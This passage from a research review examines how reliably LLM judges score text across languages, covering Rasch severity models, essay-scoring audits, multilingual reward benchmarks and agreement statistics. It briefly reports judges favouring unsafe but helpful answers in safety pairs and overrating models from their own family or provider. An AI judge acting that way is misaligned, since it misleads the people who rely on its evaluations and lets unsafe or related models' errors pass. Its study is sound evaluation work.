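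The alternative is to set the quality of each text in advance, using trusted human scores. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this for social media comments, mostly in English. Thousands of people had already rated the comments on a ten-question scale of hatefulness, so the researchers held the values derived from their ratings fixed and estimated only how nine LLMs departed from them. They also added a term for each pairing of a model with a targeted group, and 82 of these 126 terms were statistically significant. For example, every model marked comments targeting Muslims as hateful more readily than its general severity would predict.

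A multilingual team could get the analysis it needs by replacing the targeted group with the language of the text, but the human scores would first have to be comparable across languages. If one set of people scores the English and another scores the Yoruba, a difference in scores could again come from the texts or the raters. Bilingual raters who score both languages would link the two sets of scores, though they may have language preferences. This is an inference from how the model links raters.

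### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit provides the clearest measurement of severity in LLM judges. He pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays in Portuguese on the five criteria of the national school-leaving examination, each worth up to 200 points. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from four sets with different tasks and scales. (The provider withdrew access to the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through.)

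Negative figures in the table mean that the judge scored lower than people did.

| Judge | Portuguese: difference from human scores, in points out of 1000 | Portuguese: correlation with human scores | English: difference from human scores, as % of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16 |
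| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −22 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −18 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18 |

The judges' severity on the Portuguese essays varied by 219 points, but their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, 0.53, but their average scores were 149 points apart. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Subtracting 149 points from every score would not change it, so a team that chose a judge by correlation alone would not learn how severe the judge was.

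The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody knows who or how many the raters were. This makes the zero point of the severity scale uncertain but doesn't affect the distances between judges. When Sunkavalli measured severity from the judges' own average, the spread was still 219 points.

For the English essays, he had scores from two trained people per essay. Their averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale on any set, while the eleven judges' averages spanned 15–33%. Eleven raters will naturally cover a wider range than two, so he also compared standard deviations, which depend less on the number of raters. The judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained people. Trained people don't always agree this closely, as Eckes's licensed examiners show.

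Ten points on the Portuguese scale equal 1%, so ten of the eleven judges in the table look harsher in English, the language in which they have the most training text. But the two sets of essays also differ in task, rubric, scale, student population and human raters. Any of these could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that the judges penalise English. When Sunkavalli changed only the rubric, asking for one overall score for the Portuguese essays instead of five separate ones, severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. A team that compares its English and Yoruba scores on different questions will have the same trouble isolating the effect of language.

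The judges' severity varied even within one set of essays. They scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because some of the essays with the highest human scores happened to get a generous rater. A fairer test on the English essays sorted them by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with another person's. The judges narrowed the range of scores on two sets, did not narrow it on a third, and widened it on the fourth. Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores therefore can't always correct them, although it removed much of the error in Sunkavalli's tests.

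The Rasch model fitted these judges poorly. Their infit values ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, which means the scores were much too predictable. The five criterion scores came from one call and moved together, but the model treats them as separate evidence. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only descriptively and checked its conclusions against plain averages, which ranked the judges in the same order.

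### Other Rasch studies of LLM raters

Some LLM judges have scored close to human raters. *Judging the Judges*, an April 2026 conference paper, applied the same kind of model to English school writing and reports that an LLM "mirrored the overall severity of the human expert". This doesn't contradict the audit, in which Nova 2 Lite also came close, only 23 points out of 1000 from the human average on the Portuguese essays. A close match for one judge doesn't show how others will behave.

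In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), Song, Lee and Jiao found that human raters varied more than LLMs in average severity, but LLMs disagreed more about particular students and tasks. With two raters and two tasks of each type, reliability was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for LLMs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Differences in severity are easier to correct because adjusting each rater's scores by a single number can remove much of them, which doesn't work for disagreement about individual students.

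How the judges were prepared may explain some of the difference. In a closely related study, *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), a certified examiner gave ten LLMs guidance and scored examples before they marked 120 texts by American students of Mandarin. Sunkavalli's judges got only a written rubric. If Song and colleagues prepared their LLMs the same way, the examples could have brought the average scores closer together without making the models agree about each student.

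Even with that preparation, performance depended heavily on the task. Gemini 2.0's chance-adjusted agreement with one of the two human raters ranged from 0.20 on a story to 0.72 on an email, and GPT-4o's from 0.53 to 0.87. Each figure is based on only 30 texts. In the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, Jiao and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the models.

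Agreement within a panel of judges can also be misleading. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to scores from eight people and another to scores from 17 small open-weight LLMs, all for the same 1,600 English news summaries. The LLM panel separated good summaries from bad with a reliability of 0.95, against 0.86 for the people, yet the two panels' estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37. Larger panels tend to be more reliable, but the LLMs evidently agreed on something that the people valued less. In a Rasch analysis, "text quality" is whatever the panel's scores have in common, which may not be what human readers mean by the term.

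Cong and colleagues then looked at the cases where scores strayed furthest from each model's predictions. The cases for people and for LLMs hardly overlapped (a correlation of 0.15). When the researchers kept only the three expert raters and the seven largest LLMs, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but for the hard cases it was still only 0.09. Texts that are hard for people to score therefore aren't necessarily hard for an LLM judge.

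### When a rater can't tell good from bad

The standard model describes a rater with a single number for severity. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that this model assumes every rater is competent, even if some pass more people than others. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds that the model treats all raters as equally consistent and all criteria as equally good at separating strong work from weak. The model also assumes that the criteria measure one underlying quality.

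These assumptions are reasonable for licensed examiners but doubtful for a judge that knows the language poorly. A judge that barely reads Yoruba may give scores that have little to do with the text. No value of the severity term can represent that, because the term only captures how harsh or lenient a judge is.

Generalised versions of the model add a slope, which measures how strongly a rater's scores respond to quality. In the pass-or-fail case:

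log-odds of a pass = slope × (text quality − rater severity)

Suppose a rater of average severity judges two texts with qualities of +1 and −1. With a slope of 1, as in the ordinary model, the texts pass 73% and 27% of the time. With a slope of 0.2, they pass 55% and 45% of the time, and with a slope of 0, both pass 50% of the time. If a judge is less competent in Yoruba than in English, its slope should therefore be lower in Yoruba, whether or not its severity changes. This is an inference from the mathematics, and measuring it would require estimating a separate slope for each judge in each language.

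Mignemi and colleagues' model gives each rater and each criterion its own contribution to the slope, and allows for raters being unusually harsh or lenient towards a particular subject. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a related model that predicts the chance of getting at least a given score. They estimate a separate slope for each version of a judge's prompt, including versions with typing errors or extra line breaks, to test whether trivial changes affect how the judge measures quality. They warn that slopes are hard to compare if one judge uses all five scores and another uses only 3, 4 and 5. This is likely to be a problem with judges that show central tendency.

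Researchers disagree about whether to add slopes. In the Rasch tradition, which Sachdeva and Boudol defend, poor fit is information about the raters or the scale, and analysts shouldn't adjust the model to make it disappear. If a judge's Yoruba scores fit badly, a strict Rasch analyst would investigate the judge or remove it, while an analyst with a generalised model would give it a low slope so that its scores counted for less. For a team with one bad judge on a good panel, the two approaches lead to much the same decision. The slope also shows how much ability the judge still has, but estimating it well takes more data.

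If the whole panel reads Yoruba badly, neither fit statistics nor slopes are reliable. Fit statistics compare a judge with the pattern in the panel's own scores, so judges that are all guessing can appear to fit well. If each judge's Yoruba scores fall in a narrow range, the judges may be unable to tell the answers apart, or the answers may be about equally good. The team can't tell which from the scores alone, because halving the slopes has the same effect on them as halving the differences in quality. It also needs Yoruba texts that people already know to be good or bad.

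## Where judges lose the ability to tell better answers from worse

A judge that guesses picks the better of two answers about 50% of the time. On a benchmark of answer pairs in 23 languages, the better judges of 2025 scored only a point or two below their English results. But in January 2026, two capable open models scored close to 50% on Yoruba and Swahili.

### Five steps in a judgement

Suppose an older woman asks the health assistant, in Yoruba, about her feverish grandchild, and a judge must choose between two Yoruba answers. The judge has to read the question and the answers, know which advice is correct, recognize good Yoruba, and apply the rubric. A weak command of the language can cause a mistake at any of these steps.

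An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed list. Developers build the list from sample text, so a common English word usually gets its own token, while a word in a language that is rare in the sample may break into several fragments. A fragment means little by itself, so the model has to learn from many examples how fragments combine. A judge that has seen few examples may miss a tone mark that changes a word's meaning.

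Long token sequences do not always make a judge worse. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) translated 20,000 English training examples into six European languages. The French, Italian and Spanish versions had more tokens than the Danish, Dutch and German ones, but one of the paper's judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was about as accurate in French, Italian and Spanish as in German and Dutch. Splitting text into more tokens probably does more harm when the model has also seen little of the language, though this comparison cannot show that.

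A judge that can explain in English how to treat a fever may fail to recognise the same treatment described in Yoruba. A model that learned about medicine mainly from English has to connect Yoruba words to concepts it formed from English text. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 72 languages and found that they still did best with English instructions and English reasoning. This may be because the models' knowledge is centred on English, or because they had more training in English reasoning. Some local facts, such as what people call a particular remedy, may hardly appear in English text.

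Judging the writing requires knowledge of what sounds natural and polite. Yoruba speakers address an elder with the plural pronoun *ẹ*, not the singular *o*, but English uses "you" for both. A judge that relies on English equivalents could miss that one answer is rude.

Finally, a judge can understand both answers and still apply the rubric badly, for example by preferring a detailed answer to a safe one. It would consistently prefer the wrong answer on pairs that test safety, and so score below 50%. A judge that understood nothing would score about 50%, unless a superficial feature such as length happened to correlate with quality.

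### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

A judge seems likely to misgrade answers to questions it would get wrong itself. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this with 11 judges on 21 tasks. Each judge answered the questions and then marked three other models' answers as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the judges' F1 scores for identifying correct answers were 86–91 out of 100 on questions they had answered correctly and 33–55 on the others.

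Most of that gap may have little to do with knowledge. The questions a judge gets right tend to be easy, so most of the answers it has to mark on those questions are correct too. A judge that approves everything gets an F1 of 92 if 85% of the answers are correct, but only 40 if 25% are. The real judges did lean towards approval, marking 11 to 22 percentage points more MMLU-Pro answers correct than they should have.

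When Lin and colleagues then controlled for whether the answer being marked was correct, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging an answer to it correctly was only 0.13 to 0.29 on MMLU-Pro. A judge can therefore sometimes grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself, perhaps because spotting a flaw is easier than finding a solution. The study did not compare languages, but the tendency to approve would be a particular risk in Yoruba, where the judge can check less of what it reads.

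Judges also miss mistakes that they would make themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each judge's own answers as the answer key for other models. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers they shared. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked down correct answers it did not know. The overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own family or provider. A Yoruba assistant and its judge may have learned from much of the same small body of text, which would make shared mistakes more likely.

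People can label a sample of answers to correct for a judge's errors. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### Same-language pairs in fifteen languages

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Xiaolin Zhou and colleagues used MMMLU, a professional translation of English exam questions in 57 subjects into 14 languages. They showed a judge the correct option and one wrong option from each question and asked it to pick the better answer. They kept the same 11,478 questions in every language and showed each pair in both orders.

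The seven judges were GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of Qwen3, Aya Expanse 32B, and two models trained as judges, Prometheus 2 8x7B and M-Prometheus 14B. On average they did best in the European languages, worse in the Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. The amount of text on the web does not fully explain this order, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which have more. The researchers suggest that similarity to English also matters.

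Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen3 model performed close to chance on Yoruba and Swahili. This is less surprising for the smaller Qwen3, which was among the weakest open judges. But Llama was one of only two models to rank first among the open judges in at least one language, so a good reputation as a judge does not guarantee even basic competence in Yoruba.

The researchers also translated only the question or only the answers. For most judges and languages, translating the answers lowered accuracy more. This is probably because a judge can sometimes reject an absurd answer without understanding the question, but it cannot compare two answers it cannot read. Llama and the smaller Qwen3 were exceptions on Yoruba and Swahili, where their accuracy was too low for the comparison to mean much. (The printed formulas for the same-language test swap the two labels, but the text is clear.)

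The gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in psychology, business and economics. Formulas and numbers look much the same in any language, but questions about social institutions depend more on wording and background knowledge. A team that tests its judge on arithmetic in Yoruba will probably overestimate how well the judge grades health advice in Yoruba.

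These results mostly concern reading and factual knowledge. Choosing between a right and a wrong exam option is close to taking the exam, so the test cannot separate judging from answering. It is also a poor measure of how well judges assess writing quality, since both options are short and come from the same professional translation. The judges had to reply with only "1" or "2". GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, but the open judges could not write out their reasoning, and some might have done better if they had.

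### The 2024 baseline

Two benchmarks from 2024 gave the first broad measurements. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used Google Translate to translate RewardBench, an English benchmark, into 23 languages. Each language has roughly 2,900 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The researchers tested 25 models of three kinds: prompted judges, reward models, and chat models trained directly on preference pairs, whose word probabilities can serve as scores.

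Prompted judges lost an average of 3% from English to the other languages, and the worst of them lost 6%. The other two kinds each lost more than 8% on average, and as much as 13%. This table gives pairwise accuracy for five of the ten best models:

| Model | Kind | Spanish | German | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Hebrew | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted judge | 84.7 | 84.5 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 81.9 |
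| Gemma 2 9B | Prompted judge | 77.6 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Prompted judge | 72.7 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 68.1 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 79.8 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 64.0 | 74.2 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Preference-trained chat model | 72.1 | 73.6 | 69.3 | 63.7 | 59.4 | 59.8 | 57.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy hardly changed between these languages, but the URM reward model was nearly 16 points less accurate in Hebrew than in Spanish, a gap that an average over the benchmark's 23 languages would hide. None of the 23 is a sub-Saharan African language, so the benchmark doesn't measure how accurate judges are in Yoruba.

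Poor translation causes some of the loss. When Gureja and colleagues replaced an open translation model with the better Google Translate, accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points.

*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) relied less on translation. Its main test has 4,981 answer pairs in 18 languages and includes tasks that depend on a particular language, such as recognising rhymes and noticing when words from another language have slipped into an answer. Ten of the twelve judges and reward models scored below 70%. A small reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored highest overall at 76.2%, just ahead of GPT-4 at 74.6%.

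Skywork's lead over GPT-4 comes from the safety pairs. GPT-4 chose the safe answer in only 43% of them, while Skywork chose it in 82%. Without these pairs, GPT-4 would have averaged about 83% and Skywork 75%. GPT-4's safety result looks more like a preference for helpful but unsafe answers than a failure to understand them.

Averaged over all twelve models, accuracy was 12.8% lower in low-resource languages than in English on the linguistic tasks and 18.4% lower on safety, but higher on mathematics. Son and colleagues believe the model that wrote the solutions made cruder mistakes in low-resource languages, so its wrong solutions were easier to spot. Higher accuracy can therefore reflect easier pairs rather than a judge's better knowledge of the language.

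Another part of MM-Eval uses the same content in 122 languages. The good answer is a human-translated reading exercise, and the bad one mixes passages, questions and options from different exercises. A judge should easily score the first higher, but the average scores for good and bad exercises were closer together in lower-resource languages. MM-Eval divides the gap in each language by the judge's largest gap in any language, then averages the results. A score of 1 means the gap is equal in every language. Commercial judges scored about 0.8 or more, while open judges and reward models struggled to get above 0.6.

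A judge's average scores can move towards the middle because it gives some good answers a 1 and some bad answers a 5. Prometheus 2 8x7B made both errors. It gave a good exercise 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it complained of a flaw that did not exist. It gave a bad exercise 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where it praised the passage for supporting the question. A team would have to look at individual scores to distinguish this pattern from true central tendency, in which a judge gives mostly middle scores.

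### Newer results on the same tests

Judges have improved a good deal since 2024. Anugraha and colleagues ran both benchmarks and the English RewardBench in October 2025, with these accuracies among others:

| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench (23 languages) | MM-Eval (18 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0 | 84.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
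| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6 | 89.0 | 76.3 |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 |

The two Qwen3 judges differ by less than two points in English, but the smaller one loses 3.5 points on M-RewardBench and the larger one only 1.3. Nemotron and GPT-OSS-120B score almost the same on M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark, but nearly nine points apart on MM-Eval, so a team that used only M-RewardBench would miss the gap. Prometheus 2 8x7B scored 68.4% on MM-Eval in the original study and 64.3% in this one, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

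In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported an M-RewardBench average of 90.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 88.2% for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Newer judges are not always better: Magistral Small, from September 2025, scored 78.9%, below GPT-4 Turbo's 83.5% in 2024. The paper's separate results for six western European languages imply that Qwen3.6 was about half a point less accurate in the other 17 languages than in those six, and Skywork more than three points less accurate.

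M-RewardBench may now be too coarse to measure the competence gap of the best judges. Their remaining gap of one or two points is no larger than the effect of changing the translation system. Even after corrections, native speakers disagreed with the benchmark's verdicts on 2% to 6% of the pairs they checked in Spanish, Hindi and Indonesian. M-RewardBench also leaves out the languages in which *Fairness or Fluency?* found judges close to guessing, so it can't show how large the gap is in those languages.

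### Writing a language and judging it

A model that writes good Yoruba may not judge it well. Aya Expanse 32B was designed for multilingual use, yet the much smaller Gemma 2 9B judged more accurately in every language for which M-RewardBench lists separate results. Aya's accuracy fell less than Gemma's between English and the other languages in two of the four categories, chat-hard and safety, but it started from a lower level.

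Aya did better than Gemma at comparing translations between English and German or Chinese (81.6% against 76.9%). Skill in a language may help most when a model is judging the language itself, and less when it is judging safety or reasoning. That would explain both results, but two models are not enough to establish it.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is a reward model that writes no text. Its developers trained Qwen3-8B, which already handles many languages, on English preferences alone. The resulting model scored 88.2% on M-RewardBench, while Anugraha and colleagues measured 86.6% for Qwen3-8B as a prompted judge. The two figures come from different studies, but they suggest that a model can become a better judge in other languages without learning to write them better.

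Some evidence supports the assumption. Anugraha and colleagues also tested models on INCLUDE, a set of knowledge questions in 44 languages, and the seven general-purpose models ranked in almost the same order there as on MM-Eval. But INCLUDE tests question answering, not writing, and stronger models tend to do better at both. Lin and colleagues also found that better answerers were generally better judges, although answering a particular question correctly was only weakly related to judging answers to it correctly.

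A proper test would measure how well one model writes and judges in each of many languages, and none of these studies did that. The evidence so far supports using writing ability to shortlist judges, but not to choose one without testing it.

### What translated tests leave out

Translation preserves an answer's content better than it preserves qualities specific to one language. An English pair cannot contain a mistake in the choice between *o* and *ẹ*, so its Yoruba translation will not test whether a judge notices one. If the same system translates both answers, it may also give them similar faults and a similar level of formality. Translating an idiom literally can make a good answer sound odd, and paraphrasing it plainly removes the idiom that the judge should have understood.

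Researchers leave out local knowledge even earlier, when they choose the questions. Gureja and colleagues removed some prompts containing English-specific concepts that do not translate well. This made the comparison between languages fairer but added no questions that matter only in Hindi or Indonesian. They also found that people sometimes preferred one answer in English and the other in translation. In those cases, a benchmark that reuses the English verdict would mark a judge wrong for agreeing with local readers.

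*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on a Polish exam for members of the board that hears appeals over public contracts. Another LLM graded the answers, and its grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. Without an equivalent exam in English, it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the Polish language, to Polish law, and to the difficulty of grading legal arguments. Still, a judge's M-RewardBench score for Polish would not have shown the team whether that judge could grade this exam.

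Son and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful reward models are in practice. Five reward models each picked the best of 32 solutions to competition mathematics problems in several languages. The models' ranking on MM-Eval closely matched their performance on this task (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), but their rankings on RewardBench and M-RewardBench did not. The study covered only five models and only mathematics, so it is weak evidence that translated tests are less predictive, and it provides no evidence about idiom or local knowledge.

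### Predicting the loss in an untested language

Judges tend to be less accurate in lower-resource languages, but the language with the lowest accuracy on M-RewardBench, averaged over all models, was Arabic, at 62.8%, even though it is in the highest class of the 2020 resource scale. Portuguese had the highest accuracy, at 68.7%. Judges did better on average with the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets than with other scripts, but their accuracy in Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet, was about as low as in Arabic.

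Similarity to English could explain why judges do better in Italian than in Chinese, but the studies cannot separate its effect from those of script, language family or the quality of the available text. European languages tend to have several of these advantages at once. *Fairness or Fluency?* provides evidence from only two African languages, Swahili and Yoruba, which is too few to generalize about a continent with some 2,000 languages.

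How much accuracy is lost outside English depends on the judge as well as the language. On M-RewardBench, models' English accuracy correlated strongly (0.92) with their average accuracy in other languages. It was a poorer predictor of the size of the loss, as the two Qwen3 judges show. The loss is likely to be larger with a small judge, in a language that has little text and is unlike English, and on questions about society or local life. Nobody has combined these factors into a formula that reliably predicts the loss for a new language.

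A simple trial would probably be more informative than any of them. The reading exercises behind MM-Eval's 122-language test include Yoruba, so a team can check whether its judge scores a coherent Yoruba exercise above one whose passage and question do not belong together. A judge that often fails this test should not grade medical advice in Yoruba. Even if it passes, it may still miss a wrong dose in an otherwise fluent answer, which is much harder to notice than a mismatched passage and question.

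## Agreement across languages, between judges and with people

Pairwise accuracy requires an answer key, which most real answers don't have. Teams therefore usually measure whether a judge agrees with its own verdicts in another language, with other judges, or with people. Published figures for multilingual judges range from almost no agreement to almost perfect agreement, partly because studies use different statistics.

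### What the statistics measure

Percentage agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose people have checked 100 of the health assistant's replies and found 90 of them safe. A judge that calls every reply safe agrees with them 90% of the time but misses all ten unsafe replies.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each gave out labels at random, at their usual rates:

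kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, people call 90% of replies safe and the judge calls 100% safe, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. Another judge might catch eight of the ten unsafe replies and wrongly flag eight safe ones. It would also agree with people 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.56. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and researchers often call values above 0.6 "substantial" by convention.

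Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more raters, estimating chance agreement from their pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. It can handle missing scores and treat a one-point difference as less serious than a three-point one. Rank correlation measures only how closely two raters agree on the order of the texts. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

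These statistics can give very different results for the same scores. Suppose a person gives four Yoruba answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| Statistic | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% | Chance, and the size and direction of each disagreement |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | The size and direction of each disagreement |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.28 | The same, and which rater gave which label |
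| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.71 | The direction of each disagreement |
| Rank correlation | 1 | Severity, and how far apart the scores are |

The judge here is one point too harsh but ranks the answers perfectly. None of the five statistics can show which of the two raters is right.

### One judge on parallel answers

A judge that reads every language equally well should give an answer and its translation the same verdict. Fu and Liu (2025) tested this in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* with five models on five tasks that together covered 25 languages: question answering, school mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue. The judges marked the same answers in each language as correct or incorrect, and also scored them from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu then treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement between them with Fleiss' kappa.

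They report an average of about 0.3. The mean of their printed results is somewhat lower, at 0.24 for the correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for the 1–5 scores. This table averages each judge's results over the five tasks:

| Judge | Answers marked correct | Kappa, correct or incorrect | Kappa, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 82% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 85% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
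| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

These values make the judges look more erratic than they were. Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct". A perfect judge would have used only that label, which makes chance agreement 100% and kappa impossible to calculate. A nearly perfect judge can get a very low kappa because chance agreement is still close to 100%. GPT-3.5 marked 97.7% of the question-answering items correct and had a kappa of 0.14. Calculating from those two figures, its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. The highest Fleiss' kappa for any of the five judges on any task was GPT-4o's 0.54 on summaries, where its verdicts in two languages matched only about 79% of the time.

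The low kappas do show that the judges made mistakes on different answers in different languages. By the same calculation, when GPT-3.5 rejected an answer in one language, it rejected the same answer in another language only about 16% of the time. Its rejections therefore depended little on the content that the versions shared. Some versions may have been worse than others, but Fu and Liu chose the datasets for their parallel content.

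Agreement with the English verdicts was higher for European languages. On question answering, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 for Spanish and German. On mathematics, the agreement between one judge's verdicts in Telugu, a language of southern India, and its verdicts in English was only 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Consistency showed no steady trend across versions of Qwen 2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and on translation the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest.

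Despite its multilingual training, Aya Expanse was no more consistent than Qwen. Fu and Liu conclude that multilingual training does not directly improve consistency, but Aya and Qwen differ in many other ways. A better test would compare the same model with and without the extra multilingual training. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Two changes helped somewhat. Asking GPT-4o for a short explanation with its score raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on question answering, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 on translation. A majority vote of the three open models was more consistent than the worst of them in eight of ten comparisons, but more consistent than the best in only two.

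### Rankings of models in three related languages

A team that only wants to know which model is best may not mind if individual scores change, as long as the ranking stays the same. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, drawing the industry, the customer's problem and other settings from the same lists. GPT-5-mini then judged 100 conversations per model in each language.

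The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were stable across the three languages. Kendall's tau was at least 0.70 between any two languages, and at most three of the 15 pairs of models changed order.

In another test, the judge had to infer the settings used to generate each conversation, such as the industry or whether the support agent was a human or a bot. The ranking depended heavily on the language. GPT-4.1-mini's conversations ranked first in Estonian, Llama 3.3 70B's in Finnish and Claude Sonnet 4's in Hungarian.

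Chung and Freienthal's main claim is that coherence rankings also failed to carry over between languages, with a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. But their table of average scores puts the six models in almost the same order in all three languages, which would give a tau of 0.8 or more, and an appendix describes the Finnish–Hungarian ranking as stable. Until someone resolves this conflict, the paper is better evidence that grammar and fluency rankings carry over than that coherence rankings do not.

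Even a real change in ranking would not prove that the judge erred, because these conversations were not translations of one another and a model can write better Hungarian than Estonian. Chung and Freienthal think the judge is the more likely cause, since the conversations were similar in content across languages on automatic measures, but they can't rule out real differences in quality.

### Why judges can agree and be wrong

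Agreement between judges is easy to measure because nobody has to read the language, but judges can agree and still be wrong. If two judges both rate any Yoruba reply that opens with a warning as safe, they will agree on every dangerous reply that opens that way. Judges with a poor command of Yoruba have to rely on the few cues they can recognise, and these may be the same for all of them, especially if the judges were trained on much of the same text.

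Chung and Freienthal ran their settings test on Finnish conversations with six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B, and the judges' results were nearly identical. Three of the settings had only two options: email or chat, human or bot, junior or senior. The judges got these right about 48–57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Chung and Freienthal suspect that the conversations often did not reveal the settings. A team that saw only that the judges had similar results might have concluded that the test was working.

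More recent judges can share errors too. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to detect answers that advanced an official Chinese narrative, in response to prompts in two languages. Of the answers that at least two of three human experts had flagged, Claude found 44% and GPT-5.5 found 46%. When the judges flagged an answer, the experts usually agreed. Both judges therefore erred toward flagging too few answers, though some of the cases they missed may be doubtful because the experts were not very consistent with one another.

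In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a study of astronomy questions, two frontier models from different companies agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, while the human readers agreed at only 0.17. The human labels were too inconsistent to establish whether the models were right, and the models' agreement does not establish it either.

Judges can also agree because they follow the instructions better than people do. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 with three human annotators on safety labels. The models were unanimous more often than the annotators in all three categories of harm. The researchers examined 91 cases where the models' majority label differed from the annotators' and found that the annotators had often picked a single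 category when several could apply. High agreement between judges can therefore reflect either a shared error or a shared correct reading, and a team needs evidence from outside the panel to tell which.

### A safety test in ten languages

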